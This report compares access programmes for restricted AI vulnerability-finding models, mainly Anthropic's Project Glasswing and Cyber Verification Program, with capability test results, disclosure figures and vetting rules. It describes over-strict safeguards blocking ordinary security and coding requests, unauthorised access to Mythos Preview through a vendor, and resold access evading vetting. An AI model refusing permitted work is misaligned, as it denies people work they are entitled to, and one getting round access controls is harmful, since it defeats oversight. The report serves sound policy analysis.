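# Access programmes for AI vulnerability-finding tools: how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ, and whether the programmes can be made interoperable

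## Why some vulnerability-finding models are restricted, and what interoperability would mean

An AI developer uses an access programme to give vetted people or organisations capabilities that its ordinary customers do not get. Since early 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each set one up for their strongest tools for finding security flaws in software. A security team that wants to use all three companies' tools has to apply three times, because each company has its own tiers, evidence requirements and terms. The programmes would be interoperable if one could reuse what another had collected, decided or found. How far that is possible depends on what each company restricts and why.

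### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner would not allow, such as crash or reveal private data. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day vulnerability is one the software's developers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of an invitation-only programme, describes vulnerabilities that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in three pieces of software. A 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg was on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching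 the problem. The model also chained together several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

Finding a suspected flaw is the first of several steps. The flaw may turn out to be harmless or impossible to reach, so someone has to validate it, often by writing a small exploit (a "proof of concept") that makes the software fail. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder then reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainer and publishes the details only after a fix or an agreed date. The maintainer writes and releases a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Anthropic held back the details of its three examples until patches existed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that the company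 had the details when it published the hash, without revealing them.

Work is piling up at the later steps. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). As of early November, officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

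### Why the prompt is not enough

A model might be asked to find a flaw in some source code and write an exploit that proves the flaw is real. The request might come from the code's maintainer, a penetration tester (whom a client pays to break into its systems and explain how), or a criminal. All three would send the same prompt and want the same answer. Their requests differ in who owns the software, whether the owner agreed, and what happens to the exploit afterwards. If the model's developer sees only the prompt, it has only the sender's word for any of this.

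Security people call such work dual-use. Many requests are easier to classify, such as one to patch a known bug, which is very likely defensive, or one for ransomware, which is very likely offensive. Validation is harder to classify because an exploit that convinces a maintainer that a bug is real also works for an attacker until users install the patch.

Attackers already use tools built for defenders. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), and several sectors report attackers using frameworks originally built for red teaming (authorised mock attacks). The attackers run these frameworks on cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers of commercial services. The agency added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, so this is evidence that the tools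 are dual-use, not that criminals are finding zero-days with them. Reselling also limits what vetting can achieve, because a developer can vet an account holder carefully and still know nothing about the people who buy access from them.

If a developer refuses every request to find vulnerabilities, it denies help to people who fix software as well as those who attack it, and if it answers every request, it helps both. With an access programme, the developer tries to help only those who fix software by finding out who is asking.

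### How strong the capability is

Restricting these models makes sense only if they are highly capable. The clearest public evidence that they are comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for models to attack. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest range in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

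The range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The headline figures of five hours and $50 come from the single fastest run.

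Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes test conditions that limit what can be concluded from this result. The range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. It was smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether either model could get in from outside or stay unnoticed once inside.

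The institute also ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The test is therefore closer to the access a vetted team could have than to an ordinary subscriber's, because the public version has safeguards on, while an approved user may get a version with fewer refusals, though still monitored by the developer.

Progress has been quick since spring. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

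A range tests breaking into a network, which is related to finding new flaws in real software but is a different skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, covers flaw-finding more directly, using a suite of challenges built on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

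OpenAI's threshold for "Critical", its highest cyber risk rating, covers both kinds of skill. A model meets it if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI rates both Astra models as Critical. The range result supports that rating on the second criterion. Irregular's blank in the Elite category suggests more caution about the first, at least for GPT-6 Astra.

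### Structured access and differential access

The idea of giving people conditional access to a dangerous capability is older than these models. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the idea and argued for it at a time when AI researchers mostly debated which models and code to publish and which to keep secret. Shevlane pointed out that people can use a model without having a copy of it. Anyone who has the model file can copy it, retrain it to remove its restrictions and pass it on. If they use the model through an online service instead, they can do their work without the file, and the provider can limit what they use it for.

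Shevlane argues that developers cannot publish only the know-how needed for safe uses, because users either know too little to use a technology at all or know enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was sometimes offensive. Users could not generate any text without that code, but they could find a substitute online and then use the chatbot without restriction.

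On this account, a controlled service needs two kinds of protection. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Developers can build use controls into the software or apply them through procedures. For example, a company that does not want its language model giving medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its users and turn away those who want diagnoses. The cyber programmes of 2026 rely heavily on procedural controls. A developer that runs its model as a service can also shut out a user or withdraw a capability later, which it cannot do once the model is a file on other people's computers.

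In 2022, Shevlane also briefly addressed the objection that restricting access concentrates power in technology companies, replying that developers could outsource access decisions to other actors, or governments could regulate them. Shared vetting would be one way to put this into practice.

In 2025 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applied this line of thought to cybersecurity but changed its emphasis. They were concerned that developers were asking how a capability might do harm but hardly ever whether the right defenders could get access to it. They proposed "differential access", which they describe in Lawfare as a strategy to tilt the cybersecurity balance toward defence. It includes three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous.

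"Promote Access" is for lower-risk capabilities, which the developer opens widely and encourages defenders to adopt. "Manage Access" is for medium-risk capabilities, and the developer sorts users into tiers. In the researchers' sample scheme, makers of major operating systems get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller trusted groups, such as security researchers, can write proof-of-concept exploits but cannot get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets the version with ordinary safeguards. "Deny by Default" reserves the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state, for a select few defenders. The researchers want some defenders to benefit even from these capabilities, because attackers may steal a model or build their own, and defenders would be unprepared if the developer had shut them all out.

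Tiered access has drawbacks. Someone has to run the checks, and well-funded firms tend to pass them more easily than water utilities, schools and hospitals, which are frequent targets with little money for security. The same researchers, in a Lawfare article on the 2026 programmes, complained that neither Anthropic's small cohort nor OpenAI's broader scheme had a concrete plan for using access to improve defence where the need is greatest. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds that developers choose their users without knowing all the threats, because governments hold intelligence that companies do not.

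Restricting a model also gives defenders only a temporary head start. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to AI Security Institute findings in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps, beginning with Mythos Preview. But if the lead is still about that short, a team that spends two months on applications loses half of a four-month head start. This is probably the best practical reason to care whether it must apply three times.

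### What a developer can restrict

Developers can restrict access at four levels: the model, its safeguards, the harness and the user's permission to log in. Anthropic restricted the model itself in April 2026, offering Mythos Preview only to its launch partners and about 40 other organisations. The safeguards are the refusals the model is trained to make and classifiers, which are separate programs that detect or block risky requests. A developer can relax these safeguards for some customers while everyone uses the same underlying model. Anthropic's three-tier Cyber Verification Program has included reduced blocking since 6 October 2026. OpenAI likewise reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved users of its Daybreak programme.

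The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs it repeatedly and checks its results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic found that the right harness let models complete multi-stage network attacks that they had previously failed to complete. A developer can therefore keep a powerful harness to itself, or offer it only as a finished product for a narrow task. Restrictions on the user determine which people and organisations may log in and what they may use the model for. For example, a firm might have permission to test its own systems but not those of its clients.

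Some of these four are easier to share between companies than others. Whether a firm exists, employs the people it says it does and has a client's permission to test a network doesn't depend on which developer is checking, but a setting on Anthropic's classifiers does not apply to OpenAI's.

### Eight layers at which programmes could connect

Interoperability is often taken to mean mutual recognition, in which one programme accepts another's vetting decision in place of its own. That is only one of the possibilities, and a demanding one. Two developers could exchange vulnerability reports, for instance, while each went on vetting every applicant from scratch. There are eight layers at which programmes could connect:

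- Evidence is the material an applicant submits, such as company records or a security audit, which a second developer could accept without demanding a fresh set.
- Identity is the means of establishing that the person or organisation logging in to one service is the same one that another developer has already checked.
- The vetting decision is the approval or refusal itself, and mutual recognition happens at this layer.
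- A tier vocabulary is a common set of names for levels of permitted work, so that permission to write a proof-of-concept exploit covers the same activity in every programme.
- A runtime signal is a machine-readable message, sent along with a request, that tells the safeguards what this user may do.
- Monitoring is the observation of approved users at work, and developers could share its warning signs, such as activity suggesting that someone has stolen or resold an account.
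- Revocation is the withdrawal of access, which one developer could announce to the others so that a user it has expelled does not carry on elsewhere.
- Vulnerability reports are the findings themselves, which programmes could send in a common format and compare, so that a maintainer does not receive the same flaw three times.

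## Project Glasswing and access by invitation

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, whom it chose itself. Anthropic hoped eventually to offer models this capable to everyone, but it first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine those safeguards on a less risky Claude Opus model, and until they were ready, its main protection was choosing who got access.

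### Members and terms

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. Most were large technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, and the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. This made Google a customer for a rival's restricted model. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

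Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the members. After the research preview, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At those prices, a scan in which the model read 10 million tokens of code and wrote 1 million would cost $375.

The company donated a further $4 million to bodies that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The Open Source Security Foundation and its Alpha-Omega project received $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. Members could use their credits to write patches as well as to find flaws. But the sum for open-source maintainers, who would have to deal with many of the reports, was only 4% of the maximum value of the credits for running the model.

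Members were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to scan source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices, and run penetration tests. They would share information and best practices with each other only "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

At first, confidentiality agreements kept findings inside the programme. Tech Brew reports that an Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal the partners had asked for these agreements. In May, Anthropic loosened them so that members could share findings with other firms' security teams and the public, subject to the norms of coordinated disclosure. Quartz (2026) reports that US Representative Josh Gottheimer urged OpenAI and Anthropic's other competitors to adopt a similar approach.

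### How Anthropic chose the members

In April, Anthropic said it aimed to reach systems that make up a large share of the world's "shared cyberattack surface", meaning software so widely used that one flaw exposes everyone who runs it. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of the new members, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations depend on, and the group brought in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first cohort had barely covered. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access, but the announcement does not list them.

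Anthropic did not name the new members. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites sources who said they included the cloud security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

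Anthropic consulted the US government on the expansion. Within two weeks, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred the company from distributing two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. Nolan (2026) explains in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the order covered non-citizens working inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Some American members of Glasswing kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

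The government lifted the controls around the end of the month, but at first it cleared Mythos 5 only for US organisations. Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government on access for the other members, domestic and foreign (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). A foreign member therefore needed more than Anthropic's approval, which matters for any plan in which one developer relies on another's list of approved users.

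### What the members found

By 22 May the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, with most partners finding hundreds each. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the false-positive rate to be lower than that of human testers. It also reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

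In October, Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reported a much larger total of more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing had helped uncover. The partners accounted for at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scan of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these had so far received a high or critical rating.

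The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but that is an extrapolation and deserves much less weight than the count. The count itself is hard for outsiders to check because it is a total that doesn't identify the individual flaws. The open-source scan is smaller, but Anthropic publishes figures for each stage from suspected flaw to patch, so the scan provides most of what outsiders can check about the model's findings.

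### From candidates to patches

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces before anyone has checked it. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidates, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. If the 62.4% rate held for all 6,202, they would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

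The table shows these May figures alongside the 2 November totals for all severities from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. The November column covers every Claude model, not just Mythos Preview.

| Stage | Rated high or critical, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Assessed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
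| Patched | 75 | 629 |

Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 to maintainers without having the outside firms check them, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The 94.2% confirmation rate in November therefore does not cover most of the reports that maintainers received. The rate also counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainer will not fix, for instance because the affected code is hard to reach.

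VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has followed these records closely and is less impressed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Curl is only one project, and a demanding one, but it shows how far a maintainer's judgement can differ from the headline rate.

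Severity ratings have a similar problem. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A total of "high or critical" flaws therefore depends on who rated them.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) discusses VulnCheck's finding that only 217 flaws had been fixed. VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of hashes, whereas the dashboard lists 629 patches. The two records also disagreed in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Anthropic should reconcile them. But VulnCheck also compares its 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which it calls "reported findings", although most of them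 have not been reported to maintainers. A fairer measure is 629 patches for 5,087 reports, or about 12%.

### Why patching fell behind

Twelve per cent is still low, and in May Anthropic gave three reasons for the slow pace. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers get before publication. Some maintainers patch without announcing it, so Anthropic misses their fixes. The reports were also adding work for maintainers who already had too much to do.

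The first explanation has become weaker over time. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to a post on a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for that first batch, about 60% of the batch would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Unannounced patches and duplicate reports could lower this share somewhat, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

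The remaining explanation is the human labour needed to check and fix bugs. To check a candidate bug, an outside firm reproduces it, reassesses its severity, confirms that no fix exists and writes a detailed report. The maintainer then has to design a fix that breaks nothing else. A serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people. Several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

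Delay also wastes work. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November, VulnCheck had counted roughly 1,654 of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates. Anthropic removed reported duplicates from its totals, so some totals were lower in November than in October. These were all duplicates of Anthropic's own findings, and maintainers can expect more if several developers scan the same popular projects without sharing what they find.

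Flaws get fixed faster when the people who find them also own the code. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws found in Firefox. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks using a weaker, publicly available model. Anthropic attributes this speed mainly to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Fixes therefore lag most in shared code that nobody is paid to maintain, and access to a stronger model does little to help.

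For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens maintainers' deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic also promises to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. Thirty days is enough for a bug that takes two weeks to patch, if someone starts promptly. As of 2 November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports.

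### Unauthorised use

A handful of people in a private online forum seem to have been using Mythos Preview without authorisation since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this on 21 April, citing a source and documents. Two days later, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, added that the group still had access but had not used it for cyberattacks.

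Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. Jungco reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the company had no evidence that the incident went beyond that vendor's systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published a conclusion since. From what is known, the harm was small, but the episode is awkward for a programme whose main safeguard was a short list of trusted users. The reported route ran through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so careful vetting of Glasswing's members would not have closed it.

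### The case for and against invitation

Access by invitation is quick. Anthropic did not have to design an application process, publish criteria or work through a queue, and many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it. Invitation also lets an AI developer start with the most important software. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who could never have got access to the model.

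This is a fair answer to part of the complaint from HaystackID, a legal and data services company, that defenders outside Glasswing "inherit the threat model without the tool". But it does not help with software that only one organisation runs. If an attacker targets a hospital's old, custom-built records system, a safer browser does not help the hospital, and nobody at Apple or Cisco will scan the records system for it.

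The selection test also favours large organisations, because a company whose code could expose 100 million people is usually a big vendor, a big bank or a utility. Open-source maintainers were an exception, since they could apply through a separate scheme called Claude for Open Source. A small penetration-testing firm has a harder time qualifying, because its value lies in testing clients' systems and it may own no important code itself. Anthropic's original Cyber Verification Program was open to such firms, but it offered them Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards, not Mythos.

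Outsiders cannot judge how well Anthropic applied its test, because it published neither the full membership nor the security requirements. Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that "opacity is not a security strategy" and that organisations with access become attractive targets themselves. That risk is a reason to keep the list private, but Anthropic could have published the requirements without naming any members. The absence of published requirements makes mutual recognition harder. If OpenAI learned that a firm belonged to Glasswing, it would know that Anthropic considered the firm important and secure enough, but not what Anthropic had checked.

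In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) objected to the secrecy about results, and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. The company has since released much more about the open-source scan, including details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended. His complaint still applies to the 129,000 flaws found by partners, which make up nearly all of the October total.

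### An outside body, and the end of the separate programme

Anthropic did not present Glasswing as permanent. In the April announcement, it invited other AI companies to help set industry standards and said it would work with leading security organisations on recommendations for disclosing flaws, patching them and sorting bug reports. It also suggested that "an independent, third-party body" with private and public sector members might be the best home for such large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. The proposal left out who would fund or run this body, and whether it would vet users as well as coordinate work on flaws.

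Six months later, on 6 October, Anthropic combined Glasswing and the older verification programme into a single three-tier scheme that security teams can apply to (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing's existing members move into Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest restrictions, where Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member.

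## Anthropic's three-tier Cyber Verification Program

The scheme that absorbed Glasswing kept the older programme's name, the Cyber Verification Program. All three of its tiers give access to the same models, from Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet families, but at higher tiers the safeguards allow more kinds of security work.

Small penetration-testing firms, which the old programme limited to Opus and Sonnet, can now qualify for access to Mythos. Mythos has also become cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the scan that would have cost $375 with Mythos Preview now costs $120.

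Many customers don't need to apply. Anyone can use the ordinary models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts, according to the 2 December version of the programme's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The October version also listed finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code. But the ordinary models' safeguards are likely to block work such as analysing malware or checking that an exploit works. Anthropic describes these safeguards as conservative enough to "block most cyber work", and security professionals had been encountering them since spring.

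### The single-level programme before October

Anthropic introduced these blocks with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. IT Brief New Zealand reports that for the later Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four groups that its safeguards treat differently: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use.

According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, in July those models blocked prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests by default. The verification programme did not unblock prohibited work, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, which has almost no defensive purpose. High-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building offensive tools, has defensive purposes, so people who did it legitimately could apply to have the block lifted. Applying was free, and the programme had only one level of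 access.

In an approval email to one applicant on 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic said it would stop blocking basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work (finding flaws for rewards that companies pay outsiders who report them), but only for the uses the applicant had described. It would still block ransomware, bulk data theft and command-and-control infrastructure (the servers attackers use to control machines they have broken into).

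The most detailed account of applying comes from AppSec Santa, a one-person security research site. Its author was studying a worm that searched infected computers for login tokens to AI coding assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code refused to help analyse the worm and linked to the application form. The author applied at noon, citing published research on the worm, and was approved by 3:27 pm, although Anthropic's target was two business days. Claude then answered the question it had refused that morning. The author still thinks the block was right, since the prompt alone did not show what the analysis was for.

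In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the researcher Helton reports waiting a few days. The block message Helton received suggested switching to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, if refusals continued. Anthropic presumably thought the older model too weak to need the same blocks. Anthropic approved both writers, and applicants it turned away have less reason to publish a timeline, so these two accounts probably make the process look smoother than it was. In July, the company acknowledged that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake.

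Users of Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June, had worse experiences. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that the model rejected anything tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another veteran researcher, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. SC Media, which collected these complaints, notes that Anthropic's announcement called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal". Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative at launch. The verification programme did not help these users because it covered only Opus and Sonnet.

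These blocks also affected people who did not work in security. yurukusa (2026), a heavy user of Claude Code, wrote a guide for engineers whose ordinary work, such as installing software on their own circuit boards or hardening their own programs, had set off the classifiers. yurukusa advises them to ask for a refund when a wrongful block forces them to restart a session, wasting tokens they had paid for.

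The classifiers have improved since then. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's safety report, Zvi cites figures showing that the rate at which they triggered on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, while they resisted deliberate attempts to bypass them about as well as before. The classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered on the same benchmark, so Anthropic's were still stricter.

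By August, Anthropic was planning to widen the programme. It announced the expansion in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. SecurityWeek reported that approved teams would first get broader permissions on Opus and Sonnet, including permission to validate vulnerabilities, and would get access to Mythos later. Anthropic introduced both at once in the October relaunch.

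### What each tier allows

These are the tiers as the help page described them on 2 December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, triaging and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, building offensive tools, developing exploits | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
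| Intended users | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, individual researchers | Penetration-testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
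| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Defense Access is open to anyone on a paid plan who can show that they do security work. An individual's approval covers only that person. The two higher tiers require an Enterprise account or a Claude Console account, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude.

Defense Access covers validating a flaw, but developing an exploit for it requires Red Team Access. Both tasks require code that triggers the flaw, and the help page does not define where validation ends and exploit development begins. In practice the boundary depends on Anthropic's classifiers, which the company warns will sometimes block permitted work in every tier. The three developers would need to define this boundary much more precisely if they wanted common terms for their tiers.

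Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for most infrastructure operators, so running a power station does not qualify a company for Specialized Access, the top tier. Applicants for that tier must show that they have authority to test infrastructure systems and list the tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Glasswing members enter this tier for the current models without needing new approval. If the 25-user limit applies to them, it would be very low for a company the size of Microsoft, but they keep their existing access, on the old terms, to the models they were already using.

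Some activities remain forbidden in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

Most of these are harms or purposes, whereas the September approval email also ruled out a technical component, command-and-control infrastructure, which red teams often need to imitate a real attacker. The new list omits this infrastructure, but Anthropic presents the list as examples, so red teams cannot assume that they may now build it. Approval also does not change the safeguards for other fields, such as biology.

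### Checking identity and security

Applicants start in Anthropic's Verification Portal, where they choose to verify as an individual or a business. An individual needs a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. A business also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Only an owner or administrator of the business's account can apply, and they submit one application for everyone who uses the account. Applicants then describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

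Next, an organisation formally declares that its security controls are in place. For Defense Access, it must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and replace its API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify its account, so anyone who copies the key can use the account.

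Red Team Access adds several requirements:

- multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, such as a hardware key that will not work on a fake login page
- accounts on the company's own email domain
- devices that the organisation controls
- limits on outgoing network connections
- background checks on staff

Specialized Access adds single sign-on, which puts all logins through one company system, and managed devices with malware protection.

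These controls guard against stolen accounts and resold access, which identity checks alone would miss. Anthropic can see whether an account uses API keys, but it has to rely on what the firm reports about background checks.

The help page gives conflicting instructions on API keys. Applicants to the two higher tiers should replace their keys every seven days under the application instructions, but must turn them off under the instructions for switching on access. A firm can satisfy both by turning its keys off.

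### Evidence for Red Team Access

Red Team applicants also have to prove that offensive testing is their real work. The evidence depends on the kind of applicant:

| Applicant | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Penetration-testing firm | One of: a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
| Smaller testing firm with none of these | All of: business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract document, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
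| In-house red team | Proof of the company's security programme, details of the team, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and one proof of skill |
| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme |

CVE is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A CVE Numbering Authority can add entries to it, and a CVE credit names whoever found the flaw. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an international association. CREST accredits testing firms, CHECK is the British government's scheme for firms that test public-sector systems, and a FedRAMP 3PAO assesses cloud services for the US government.

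An in-house team can prove that its company has a security programme by citing the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a paid bug bounty scheme at least 12 months old, or a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report (both common forms of outside security audit). Infrastructure operators may instead cite a security obligation that applies to their sector, and they must also be listed in their sector's registry. To prove its skill, the team can offer members' certifications, public research or a redacted report of an internal test.

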